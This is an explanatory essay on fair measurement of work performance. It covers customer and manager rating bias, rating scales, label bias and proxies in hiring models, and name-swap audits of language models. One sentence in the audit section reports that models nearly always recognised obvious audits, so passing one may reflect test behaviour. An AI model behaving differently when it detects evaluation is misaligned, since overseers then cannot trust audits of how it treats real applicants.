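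The bias test is a noisy measure. When people take it twice, their results correlate at only about 0.56, so the real effects of bias are probably larger than those in the table. A more serious problem is that managers took the test about 17 months after the shifts in the study. Their scores could reflect earlier experiences with minority staff, and the researchers could not fully rule this out.

Across all days, minority and majority cashiers served about the same number of customers. An employer that compared only these averages might have concluded that nothing was wrong. But on days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served about 9% more customers than majority cashiers. Those days made up only about a tenth of the data, so the 9% estimate is imprecise. One explanation is that the chain had higher standards when hiring minority applicants, so the minority cashiers were better on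 average, but biased managers reduced their output enough to cancel out that advantage.

### Work that nobody counts

A count can also miss part of the job. Suppose two consultants each work 40 hours a week and bill clients for all the time they don't spend on committees. If one spends two hours on committees and the other six, they bill 38 and 34 hours. The second looks about 10% less productive, although both worked equally hard and the firm wanted the committee work done. If women get more of this work than men, even an accurate count of billed hours will understate what women contribute.

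In *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, Babcock, Recalde and colleagues studied who ends up with tasks that help the organisation but do little for the career of whoever does them. At one large public university, the chair of the faculty senate emailed 3,271 academics to ask for committee volunteers. Of the women, 7.0% volunteered, compared with 2.6% of the men.

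Women might simply like committees more, so the researchers also designed a game where the only task was to press a button. Students played in anonymous groups of three and had two minutes per round. If nobody pressed the button, each got $1. If someone did, that person got $1.25 and the other two got $2 each. Everyone therefore wanted someone else to press it. Over ten rounds, women pressed it 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times.

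When the researchers ran the game with only women or only men, the difference disappeared, and both groups pressed the button about 2.7 times on average. If women simply had a stronger fixed preference for helping, the difference would have remained. Babcock and colleagues concluded that people of both sexes expect women to volunteer, so in mixed groups men wait until a woman does.

In another version, a fourth player saw photographs of the group and asked one member to press the button. In mixed groups, a woman had a 39% chance of being asked and a man 27%, compared with the 33% expected if sex made no difference. Female players favoured asking women just as male players did. Women agreed to 76% of requests and men to 51%.

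The explanation may not hold everywhere. Choi, Jung and Kim (2026), in *Experience in the Same-Gender Environments and Low-Promotability Tasks*, adapted the game in South Korea. Women who moved from all-female groups to mixed ones again volunteered more than men. But when participants imagined being a supervisor, most gave the task to a man, so they can't have thought of it as women's work. Choi and colleagues suggest that women are less willing to risk nobody else volunteering. A rota would share out the work under either explanation, so an employer doesn't need to know which is right.

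Experiments in which students play for a dollar or two can't show how such tasks affect careers. In *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, Bircan, Friebel and Stahl (2025) provide evidence from a real employer, though on leading projects, which, unlike those tasks, helps people get promoted. They analysed over 10,000 investment projects at a financial institution and found that the choice of project leaders was crucial in explaining why women won fewer promotions early in their careers. Women wanted to lead projects as much as men did, but male supervisors favoured men. Much of the promotion gap disappeared after a new chief executive arrived.

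### When a correct pace score seems unfair

A pace score can be correct and still count against people because of a disability, a pregnancy or their religion. The EPIC lawyer who called warmth scores pseudoscience was attacking the measure itself, which is harder to do when a scanner counts parcels correctly. When a correct score puts these workers at a disadvantage, the fault may lie in the measure, in the target, or in what the employer does with the score.

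Suppose a warehouse expects packers to average 100 parcels an hour over an eight-hour shift. One packer does 104 an hour but spends half an hour of the shift in prayer, so he finishes 780 parcels, averages 97.5 an hour and misses the target. If the employer wants to know how fast he works, its measure is wrong because it should divide by the 7.5 hours he spent packing. But 780 is the right figure if the employer is interested in his output for the day, and letting him stay half an hour longer would then take him past the 800 parcels expected.

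Changing the hours in the formula won't help a pregnant packer who has to avoid heavy lifting and drops from 104 parcels an hour to 90 for four months. In her case, the firm needs to examine its target of 100. The firm has a good reason for that target if it chose it because the lorries can't leave on time otherwise. But if it simply copied the pace of its fastest staff, and 85 would fill the lorries, the target is wrong and she is doing her job. Even a justified target doesn't justify every use of the score. Her slower months may be a reason to give her lighter work for now, but they are weak evidence of her pace next year and almost no evidence of whether she would make a good team leader.

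A packer with arthritis might pack 85 items an hour at a standard bench and 100 at an adjustable one. Her score of 85 then partly measures the bench, and she can complain, like the stockbrokers, that she didn't have an equal chance to produce. If no equipment helps and the work really does require 100, the measure and the target are both sound, and the score correctly shows that she can't do this particular job at the required pace. How much of the cost of keeping her on the employer should bear is a question of fairness and law that more accurate measurement can't settle.

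An employer that automatically disciplines anyone below 100 considers none of these questions and treats all three packers the same as a colleague who spent the afternoon chatting.

### Adjusting for conditions

Employers can correct for some unequal conditions by comparing workers only with others who face the same ones. The simplest method is to subtract the average for the shift:

| Packer | Shift | Parcels per hour | Shift average | Adjusted score |
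|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Night | 54 | 50 | +4 |
| B | Day | 58 | 60 | −2 |

B packs more parcels, but A does better than others on A's shift. For sales staff, a firm can use each territory's or account's past sales to predict what an average seller would make from it, then score people on how far they beat the prediction. Madden's comparison of 1996 commissions with those of 1994 is a version of this method. Houston's schools used another version to score teachers, adjusting for pupils' earlier test results.

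The method assumes that a shift's average reflects the conditions on that shift, not the people working it. If the best packers all choose nights, they raise the night average and each of them gets a lower adjusted score. The method also assumes that a condition affects everyone alike. At the French supermarkets, comparing cashiers on the same shift would not have removed the effect of a biased manager, because the manager slowed down only the minority cashiers. On days with biased managers, minority and other cashiers served about the same number of customers, so the adjusted scores would have looked fair.

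Adjustment can also hide discrimination. Adjusting for accounts is the right way to measure how well a broker sells, but it can't show whether the firm treats its brokers equally, because the firm may have assigned the accounts unequally. The two brokerages defended themselves by saying that they gave accounts to brokers who had earned more commission the year before. Once Madden controlled for the previous year's commissions, the difference between the accounts that men and women received was no longer significant. But those commissions depended partly on the accounts that managers had assigned earlier.

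Suppose two equally good brokers each earn $100,000 a year in commissions. A biased manager gives the man new accounts worth $20,000 a year and the woman accounts worth $10,000, so they now earn $120,000 and $110,000. The firm then adopts a neutral rule that gives each broker new accounts each year worth 10% of the previous year's commissions. In the first year, he gets $12,000 and she gets $11,000. Comparing the new accounts with the previous year's commissions would show that the firm treated them alike. Yet the gap between their commissions grows by 10% a year, from $10,000 when the rule starts to more than $23,000 nine years later.

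Black brokers at Merrill Lynch alleged something similar in a lawsuit. The company based account transfers partly on brokers' past revenue. It also let brokers form their own teams, and new members got credit for some of their team's existing revenue. Posner (2012), a US appeals court judge, reasoned in *George McReynolds, et al v. Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner* that if white brokers preferred white teammates, black brokers would bring in less revenue, then receive fewer accounts, and "a kind of vicious cycle will set in". The court allowed about 700 brokers to bring this claim together but did not decide whether Merrill Lynch had discriminated.

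An employer checking whether it hands out work fairly has to examine the assignments themselves and adjust only for factors that its own earlier decisions did not shape. Years since a broker qualified come much closer to meeting that condition than last year's commissions do. When Madden adjusted for experience instead of past commissions, the women's disadvantage in the accounts they received grew, because junior brokers tended to get the more valuable transfers and women were more likely to be junior.

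## Bias in ratings given by managers and customers

Managers who assign accounts and projects usually rate the results too. If the women in an office get lower ratings than the men, the managers may be prejudiced, but the women may also have done worse work, perhaps because they got worse assignments. Rater bias is only the part of the gap that comes from group membership rather than performance.

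Suppose men's ratings average 3.6 out of 5 and women's average 3.4. If the men's work was 0.2 points better, the ratings contain no bias. If both groups did equally good work, the whole gap is bias, and if the women's work was 0.1 points better, the bias is 0.3 points. If both groups averaged 3.5 but the women did better work, the ratings would be biased despite the equal averages.

The ratings are consistent with all of these explanations, so researchers need other evidence. They can compare ratings with an objective benchmark such as output, show raters identical files under different names, or check whether raters from different groups judge the same people differently.

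### Ratings compared with objective measures

Most research that checks ratings against objective measures covers black and white workers in the United States. Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman (1986), in *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance*, pooled 53 samples that had both a rating and an objective measure, such as output, absences or a test of job knowledge. White workers did better on both by almost the same amount. Race correlated at about 0.2 with each kind of measure, or a standardised difference (d) of roughly 0.4. If prejudice were the main cause of the gap in ratings, that gap should have been clearly larger than the gap in objective measures.

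Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003), in *Ethnic Group Differences in Measures of Job Performance*, found a smaller gap in ratings, with a d of about 0.27, or 0.35 after correcting for the ratings' unreliability. The gaps in objective measures were generally as large or larger. McKay and McDaniel (2006), in *A Reexamination of Black-White Mean Differences in Work Performance*, also found an average d of 0.27, with larger gaps on measures that depended more on reasoning ability. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.27 means that about 39% of black employees score above the white average.

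So a racial gap in ratings is not enough to show that managers are prejudiced. But the meta-analyses don't rule out prejudice, because bias can affect objective measures too. At the French supermarkets, biased managers slowed minority cashiers down. If such a manager then rates the cashiers accurately, the gap in ratings will match the gap in speed, and comparing the two won't reveal the bias.

The two kinds of measure also cover different parts of the job. A test of job knowledge draws heavily on reasoning and reading, while a supervisor may also be rating helpfulness or reliability. If the groups differ on the test but are equally helpful, an unbiased overall rating should show a smaller gap than the test does, so a rating gap as large as the test gap could contain a good deal of bias. These averages also combine many employers, some of which may have had very biased managers while others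 had none.

### The same file under two names

Experimenters can avoid having to find a good benchmark by making the work identical. They write one application, put a man's name on half the copies and a woman's on the rest, and assign the copies to raters at random. Any difference in the average rating, beyond chance, must then come from the name.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students* (Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues, 2012), 127 science professors at US universities assessed an applicant for a laboratory manager job. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Are Scientists Sexist?*, they rated the applicant's competence at 4.05 out of 5 on average when the applicant was presented as a man and 3.33 when presented as a woman. They also offered the man about $30,200 a year and the woman about $26,500. Male and female professors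 both favoured the man.

A much larger set of studies found the opposite. *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?*, by Honeycutt, Lewis and colleagues, reports three registered replications of the 2012 experiment, with the same materials and a wider range of academic fields, including engineering and mathematics. In registered replications, researchers commit to their methods before collecting the data. Among the more than 1,100 professors tested, the bias consistently favoured the woman, although it was smaller than the 2012 bias towards the man.

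Academics who reviewed the plan for the journal *Nature* objected that both the original and the replications used only one pair of names, John and Jennifer. One reviewer pointed out that something about those names other than sex might affect the answers. Lee Jussim, who co-wrote the replication, replied that a close replication has to use the original names. He is right if the aim is to check the 2012 result, and the objection applies equally to the original. Because they used only these names, neither study is a good guide to how professors treat women whose names suggest a different ethnic background.

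Other experiments have had results similar to those of the replications. Jussim (2025), in *More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring*, lists ten experimental papers on how professors judge academic job applicants. Seven, with about 15,000 participants in total, found more bias against men. The other three, with 616 participants in total, found more bias against women, but one of them found it only among physicists and not biologists, and another found it only for junior applicants and not senior ones.

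The list is hard to read as evidence of a general bias against women in these experiments, though Jussim is a combative critic of claims about such bias, and one study supplies about 60% of the participants on the larger side. The advantage for women is often modest. Solga, Rusconi and Netz (2023) found that professors rated female applicants 0.13 standard deviations higher on qualifications and 0.19 higher on whether to invite them to interview. Williams and Ceci (2015) reported a much more striking preference for women, two to one, but they looked at which applicant professors ranked first, and even a slight preference is enough to decide that when the candidates are equally good.

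These are also judgements of invented people on paper, so the professors had the same facts whether they read about Jennifer or John. A manager who has watched two people work for a year chooses what to notice and remember about them, and an experiment with identical files does not test that part of rating.

Evidence from real academic careers is mixed. Researchers who had disagreed about sex bias spent almost five years reviewing the evidence together. The Association for Psychological Science's *Has Academia Become More Gender-Fair for Women?* reports that they found no sex bias in recommendation letters or journal acceptances. PsyPost's *Study challenges the conventional wisdom about anti-women gender biases in STEM* reports that they also found that women and men had equal chances of winning grants, but that students' evaluations of teaching were biased against women.

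These findings do not apply to race. Quillian, Pager and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination*, pooled US experiments in which real employers received applications from fictitious candidates. They found that discrimination against Latino applicants had declined since 1989, but discrimination against black applicants had not.

### Raters from different groups

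No two employees do identical work, so a firm can look for bias by comparing how different managers rate the same people. If white managers rate white employees 0.3 points above black employees, while black managers rate the same people only 0.1 points apart, the employees' performance can't explain the difference. Either at least one group of managers is letting race affect its ratings, or the two groups see different sides of the work. The comparison doesn't show which group is more accurate, and it can't detect a bias that all managers share equally, because the gaps will match. In the 2012 laboratory experiment, male and female professors both rated the woman lower, so comparing the two groups would not have revealed the bias.

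In most firms each employee has only one manager, so managers rate different people. This weakens the method further, because the stronger employees of one group may happen to work for managers of the same group.

In *Can Gender and Race Dynamics in Performance Appraisals Be Disrupted?*, Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal examined performance ratings at a financial services firm with offices in over 20 countries. Employees of colour got lower ratings than white employees whatever the manager's race. Managers of all races may share a bias, or there may be a real difference in performance. The firm had no objective measure of performance to settle the question, so the researchers avoid calling the gaps "discrimination".

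### When managers could not see self-ratings

The same firm ran what was nearly an experiment on one possible cause of the gaps. Every autumn its employees rated themselves from 1 to 5, and managers usually saw these self-ratings before rating the employees. A manager who sees a 4 may start from 4 and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. If women rate themselves more harshly than men do, anchoring would lower the ratings their managers give them.

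The table shows average ratings relative to those of white men, calculated from Bohnet and colleagues' results for the years when managers saw the self-ratings. It compares people with the same manager, region, job level and year.

| Group | Self-rating | Manager's rating |
|---|---|---|
| White women | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Men of colour | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| Women of colour | −0.10 | −0.08 |

White women rated themselves lower than white men did, but their managers rated them slightly higher than white men. Men of colour rated themselves about the same as white men did, but their managers rated them lower. Women of colour had the lowest self-ratings and the lowest ratings from managers.

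In 2016 the firm ran short of time and didn't pass employees' self-ratings on to managers. Employees didn't know this when they rated themselves, and their average self-rating was similar to other years. Managers gave lower ratings that year, which suggests that seeing generous self-ratings normally leads managers to give higher ratings. The correlation between self-ratings and managers' ratings fell only from 0.46 to 0.41, so most of the agreement between them didn't depend on managers seeing the self-ratings.

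The gaps between groups hardly changed. Managers had already corrected for white women's modesty in normal years, so hiding it made little difference. They may also have anchored on the previous year's ratings instead, since the correlation between those and their own ratings was 0.43 in 2016, compared with 0.38 in normal years.

New employees had no earlier rating to look up, and among them, women of colour did get ratings as high as white employees' in 2016. Anchoring would predict this, but the sample was small and the effect could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The firm also hadn't chosen 2016 at random, so something else about that year may have lowered ratings. Hiding self-ratings until managers have given their own has little downside, but it probably won't close the racial gap.

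That gap was concentrated in the United States and was largest for black employees. In a simulation, Bohnet and colleagues had to raise the ratings of about 28% of black employees, chosen at random, by one point to close the gap, which implies that it was nearly 0.3 points. If ratings followed the firm's target distribution, their standard deviation was about 0.9, so d was about 0.3, close to the average in the meta-analyses. The firm was therefore fairly typical, and the cause of its gap is just as uncertain.

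### Customers' ratings of restaurant staff

Customers usually know less about a worker than a manager does, and employers can't train them to rate. But bias in their ratings is easier to study in businesses that match customers with workers largely by chance. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes a study of 25 restaurants in a US chain that seated customers with each server in turn, so servers met a similar mix of customers.

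After paying on a tablet at the table, customers could rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the restaurant. Managers used the answers to evaluate servers, although the question didn't mention the server and a slow kitchen could lower the score. The researchers had 259,281 answers from 2016, about 18% of the possible total. They inferred each server's race and sex from their name and adjusted for experience, speed, sales skills and how busy the shift was.

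Minority servers' ratings were 0.6% lower than white servers', and women's were 0.8% lower than men's. White women and minority servers of both sexes were rated 1.0% to 1.3% below white men, or about 0.1 points on a typical average of 8.75. Most servers' averages are so close together that losing 0.1 points moves someone from the middle of the ranking to the 42nd percentile, and low-ranked servers risk losing their best shifts.

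Servers might differ in unmeasured ways, such as their manner at the table. To test for this, the researchers compared ratings from members of the restaurant's loyalty programme with ratings from other customers. The same servers waited on both groups, so a real difference in service should affect both groups' ratings alike. They concluded that racial bias depended on customers' uncertainty about the service, while bias against women came from beliefs about status that familiarity does little to change. This is reasonable evidence of customer bias, though loyalty members may also care about different things than other customers do.

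The gaps also remained between servers with the same past ratings, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because past ratings are a noisy measure of skill. If two groups differed in skill, some gap would remain even among servers with equal past ratings and unbiased customers. Bias in the past ratings would have the opposite effect and hide some of the bias in the current ones. The study therefore gives better evidence of the size of the gaps than of how much of them is due to prejudice.

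### Changing the scale

An employer may be able to reduce bias in ratings by changing the rating scale, even if it can't change raters' attitudes. Rivera and Tilcsik (2019), in *Scaling Down Inequality*, studied a university that switched its teaching evaluations from a ten-point scale to a six-point one. In the most male-dominated subjects, students using the ten-point scale gave male instructors the top rating about 30% of the time and female instructors about 20% of the time. On the six-point scale, both got the top rating about 40% of the time.

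Something else might have changed at the university at the same time, so Rivera and Tilcsik also ran an experiment. Participants read the same lecture transcript under a man's or a woman's name and rated the lecturer on one of the two scales. The lecturer again got higher ratings under a man's name on the ten-point scale, but not on the six-point one. Rivera and Tilcsik's explanation is that people associate a ten, but not a six, with brilliance, and more readily see brilliance in men.

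A platform for home repairs and similar jobs made a more drastic change, replacing five stars with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Botelho, Jun and colleagues (2025) analysed it in *Scale Dichotomization Reduces Customer Racial Discrimination and Income Inequality*. The platform used ratings to calculate pay, and under the star system non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. According to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*, the data covered 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings. Non-white workers averaged 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79. Such a small gap can greatly affect pay that depends on cut-offs. If a higher rate started at 4.75, for example, the average white worker would get it and the average non-white worker would not.

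The platform switched to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings without announcing it, so workers and customers had no chance to prepare. After the switch, the gaps in ratings and income between white and non-white workers disappeared. White workers received 95.9% positive ratings, and non-white workers received 95.4%.

A coarse scale would also hide a small difference in real quality, so the gap could have disappeared even if bias hadn't caused it. Better evidence for bias comes from the researchers' online experiments, in which people rated identical work. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the researchers' own summary, reports that participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality gave non-white workers lower ratings on the five-star scale. The thumbs scale reduced this effect, as did keeping the five stars but telling people to consider only whether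 the work was good or bad.

That last result suggests that the number of points matters less than whether raters know what each point means. A customer may intend four stars as praise when the platform treats it as a poor mark, so a small prejudice can decide between four and five. A short scale alone does not guarantee fair ratings, since the financial firm in Bohnet and colleagues' study used only five grades and its racial gap persisted. The platform study covered only male workers, and according to the paper, other researchers still need to test the idea in ordinary workplaces.

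Merging grades also loses information. On the platform, 85% of customers already gave five stars, so the old scale did little to identify the best workers. But if about 96% now give a thumbs up, roughly a tenth of customers probably now give the same mark as delighted customers, though they would have given fewer than five stars before. At the university, a larger share of ratings fell in the top grade on the six-point scale than on the ten-point scale, which makes it harder to tell excellent teachers from good ones.

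A thumbs-up or thumbs-down scale can identify a worker who disappoints a third of customers, but it is a poor way to choose which of two good workers to promote. If one worker pleases 97% of customers and another pleases 95%, and each has 100 ratings, the better worker will tie with or score below the other about three times in ten. To compare good workers, the platform's researchers suggest asking several specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether the worker arrived on time, instead of asking for one overall grade. Adding up the answers restores some of the detail while keeping each question hard to misread.

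## Models trained on past evaluations, and language models used as raters

An employer that has rated its staff for years can train a model on those ratings and use it to score job applicants or candidates for promotion. The training treats each rating as an accurate measure of how well someone worked. If managers or customers gave one group unfairly low ratings, the model can learn to do the same, even if the data doesn't record who belongs to which group.

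### How a model learns to score staff

Suppose a firm has files on 2,000 current and former employees. It chooses a label, the outcome the model should predict, such as each person's average rating after two years. It then chooses features, the facts the model may use, such as qualifications, test results and words in the CV. A program fits the model to 1,600 of the files by adjusting the weight on each feature until the predictions come as close as possible to the labels. Finally, the firm validates the model by having it predict the ratings of the other 400 people and comparing the predictions with their actual ratings.

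The choice of label can introduce bias before training starts. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, gives the example of a firm that defines success as staying in the job. Its model may give lower scores to groups whose members left for reasons unrelated to their work. Researchers call such systematic error in recorded outcomes label bias.

Validation can't reveal label bias if the 400 ratings came from the same managers as the other 1,600. A model that has learned the managers' prejudice will predict those ratings better than one that hasn't, so it will look more accurate. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) formalizes the problem by assuming that everyone has a true label but the data contain only labels from a biased process. Recovering the true labels requires an assumption about how they relate to the biased ones. According to *Fairness On The Ground*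 (2021), many papers on fairness admit that their labels may be biased, but few measure the bias.

### What remains after deleting group membership

A firm that deletes sex and race from its data to prevent bias may still leave in a proxy, a feature that carries information about group membership without naming it. Suppose groups A and B are equally large and do equally good work, which deserves an average rating of 3.5. Managers give A that average but rate B 0.3 points lower. The firm deletes group membership but keeps a record of who belongs to a certain sports club, which includes 80% of B and 20% of A. Club membership has nothing to do with how well anyone works, but it indicates which group a person probably belongs to.

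Because the groups are equally large, 80% of the people with the proxy belong to B. Their average rating is therefore 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 points too low, at 3.26. Only 20% of the people without the proxy belong to B, so their average is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 points too low, at 3.44. The model learns to score people with the proxy 0.18 points lower than people without it.

| Group | Rating deserved | Managers' average rating | Model's average score |
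|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 × 3.26 + 0.8 × 3.44 = 3.404 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.8 × 3.26 + 0.2 × 3.44 = 3.296 |

Deleting group membership has reduced the gap from 0.3 points to 0.108, so more than a third of it remains. A second proxy that was equally strong, and unrelated to the first within each group, would raise the gap to about 0.16. With enough proxies, almost the whole 0.3 would return. The deletion also shifts some of the harm to members of A who belong to the club, who now lose 0.24 points.

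If the firm compares the model's scores with the managers' ratings, it will reach the wrong conclusion. The model gives B an average of 3.296 and the managers gave B 3.2, so the model appears to overrate B by about 0.1 points and underrate A by the same amount. Correcting these apparent errors would restore the full gap of 0.3.

Image recognition researchers call this the biased ruler effect. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately corrupted the labels, so the true gap in accuracy between groups was known. In one test, the gap measured against the corrupted labels was five times the true gap. With another kind of corruption, the measured gap was smaller than the true one.

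### Amazon's abandoned model

The best-known hiring model to learn from biased records is an experimental one that Amazon trained on a decade of its own CV data. The case became public in 2018. According to Webster, the model penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two all-women colleges. Amazon eventually abandoned the project. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) attributes the bias to past hiring data in which men dominated some technical roles.

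Both the word and the colleges were proxies for sex, so deleting the word would have left the colleges as a proxy. The label was also poor, because past hiring records show whom a company chose, not who would have worked well.

### A language model as the rater

An employer can use a language model without training it on the employer's own records. The developer has already trained the model on a vast amount of text, so the employer only writes an instruction, called a prompt. This avoids copying one firm's past ratings, but the model may have learned other patterns from its training.

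Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on three tasks, each with a clearer standard of performance than the last. They first asked it to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the large US companies in the S&P 500, giving it only each executive's name and company. It gave about 60% of them the middle grade on a five-point scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding".

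Rilke and Sliwka then told the model to grade by rank, with a 5 for the best fifth of chief executives and a 1 for the worst fifth. About 100 people should have received a 1, but only one did (0.2%). When the model rated five people at a time, four received a 1 (0.8%), and the ratings were more spread out, but their average went up. Human managers are lenient in much the same way, and Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned this from text containing few harsh judgments of leaders. That is plausible, though they did not test it.

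For the second task, GPT-5-mini wrote applications for three entry-level jobs at five levels of quality, and a separate copy of the model rated them. When it rated them one at a time on the ordinary scale, the worst applications mostly got a 2 or a 3. When it rated five together and graded by rank, it put close to 20% of the applications in each grade, and the grades were closer to the intended quality. But the same model created the differences in quality and judged them, so this is weak evidence that it can recognise a good human applicant.

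The third task had a right answer. In an earlier experiment, workers had typed out the text in 100 distorted images, spread over ten pages. A rater saw a worker's result on one random page and had to estimate that worker's percentage for all ten. The rater also knew that the average was 42.5%.

Suppose a worker got three images right out of ten on that page. The best estimate is above 30%, because the page may have been hard. GPT-5-mini's ratings almost exactly followed the rule 20.2 + 0.525 × the page's percentage, which gives about 36% here and is very close to the statistical optimum. Human raters with the same information also adjusted sensibly on average, but they differed widely from each other. They gave almost 10 points more when they knew the rating determined the worker's bonus, while the model's ratings did not change. The model's average error was about 9 points smaller than theirs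 without a bonus and 13 points smaller with one.

The model did very well when it was given an objective number and the average. But a firm with such data hardly needs a language model, since a spreadsheet can apply the same rule. The result also depends on fair conditions. Everyone in this experiment faced the same mix of hard and easy pages, but the French cashiers worked under unequal conditions.

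### Audits that swap names

Rilke and Sliwka did not compare groups. Researchers who compare them usually give a model the same CV under different names, as the earlier experiments did with professors. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that match CVs to job descriptions. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) reports that the models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of the comparisons by race. This figure doesn't measure how strongly the models favoured those names.

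Newer models often favour the opposite groups. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models decide whether to call back invented applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names and men. None of the later models significantly favoured either, and most favoured Black names, women or both. The table shows the gaps in callback rates for five of the models.

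| Model | Gap by race (percentage points) | Gap by sex (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of White names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

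For comparison, a field experiment with large US employers found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White names. Gao and colleagues think that developers first overcorrected for the old bias when training their models, then moved closer to neutral. The results fit that account, but the study covered only the models' decisions, not their training. A gap in favour of women or Black applicants is still unequal treatment.

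The preference for women also appears outside the United States. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format under male and female names. The women scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, a gap that would rarely matter except between closely matched candidates. The direction of the bias can also depend on what the model is asked to decide. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them, yet recommended paying them less. Some models offered women around 89 cents for every dollar they offered otherwise identical men.

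Simple tests may understate the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias when they gave models a short, plain hiring task. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, they found gaps of up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black and female candidates.

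An audit's design can affect its results as much as the applicants' names do. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models and found that being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured. The models also nearly always recognised an obvious audit, so an audit that finds no bias may show how a model behaves in tests and not how it treats real applicants.

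A model can treat groups unequally even when their average scores are equal. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found no significant average effect of demographic traits on a model's scores for freelancers, but the model gave the same qualifications different weight in different groups. If a model gives more weight to experience for men and to education for women, the two groups' average scores can match while the model underrates experienced women and educated men.

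A tool that cannot judge candidates may also pass an audit, as a promotion lottery would. Webster tested eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience. An audit therefore also needs to check whether the tool can recognise a better candidate.

### What a name swap leaves out

In real files, more than the name differs between groups, and a model may react to the other differences.

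Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 language models on CVs that had no names. They wrote 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of one ethnic group and sex. The models generally favoured the versions that suggested Chinese or White men, while those that suggested Malay or Indian women tended to rank lowest. When each version competed against the plain CV, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average.

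Some of these details might be relevant to a job, since a robotics club could suggest technical skill. But when only the stated language differed, the version that suggested a Chinese applicant still won most often in all four models tested, although no job required that language. Tan and colleagues deliberately used strong stereotypes, so their figures show how models can react but don't measure how much discrimination happens in practice.

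The style of a CV can also reveal a person's group. *Beyond the Name* (2026) kept the listed languages the same in 620 CVs, and models could still recover the writer's background from the remaining text about 76% of the time. The wording of the job advertisement also affects scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six models, which gave women lower scores when the advertisement used "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as ambition and independence. An audit that used one neutral advertisement would have missed this effect.

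Career gaps are another example, because penalizing them can lower women's scores more than men's. A name swap won't detect this penalty, because both versions of the CV contain the same gap. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that ten models tended to agree that candidates with employment gaps are equally capable. That is mildly reassuring, but a model's answer to an opinion question may not match how it scores a CV.

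Scores can be biased when people leave skills out of their files, because a model cannot count a skill that is not listed. In the United States, women list 11% fewer skills than men on LinkedIn, even with similar jobs and experience, according to figures cited in *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (Du, Dwork and colleagues, 2026).

For promotions, the model may read reviews written by managers. If a manager calls a man's project "excellent" and a woman's equally good project "solid", her review will score lower than his. An audit that changes only the name on her review will find no bias, because the word "solid" stays and the score is the same under either name.

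The same thing can happen if another language model drafts the reviews. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, gave 24 invented profiles of Italian graduates to GPT-5. The jobs it suggested for men and women did not differ significantly, but its descriptions did. It more often called women empathetic or supportive and men influential or ambitious. The study is small, but a model that later scores people for leadership could easily turn those adjectives into a gap between men's and women's scores.

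### Preferences for AI-written text and for candidates who trust AI

Language models can also favour applicants for reasons unrelated to any protected group. Privacy International's testers found that two CV-scoring products preferred CVs written by ChatGPT, possibly because models prefer text like their own. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this explanation with 2,245 CVs written by people. Language models rewrote the summary at the top of each CV, and each model then chose between its own summary and the human one without seeing the rest of the CV.

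Eight of the nine models chose their own summaries more often than the human-written ones, by 26 to 98 percentage points. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for writing quality, the larger models still had a bias of 67% to 82%. The three models checked against human judges also tended to pick their own summary when the judges thought the human-written one was better.

In a simulated shortlist, candidates who wrote their summaries with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview than those with human-written summaries. However, models did not consistently prefer their own text to other models' text. GPT-4o, for example, preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Part of the effect may therefore be a general preference for AI-written text. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) also reports a preference that does not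 depend on the candidate's quality.

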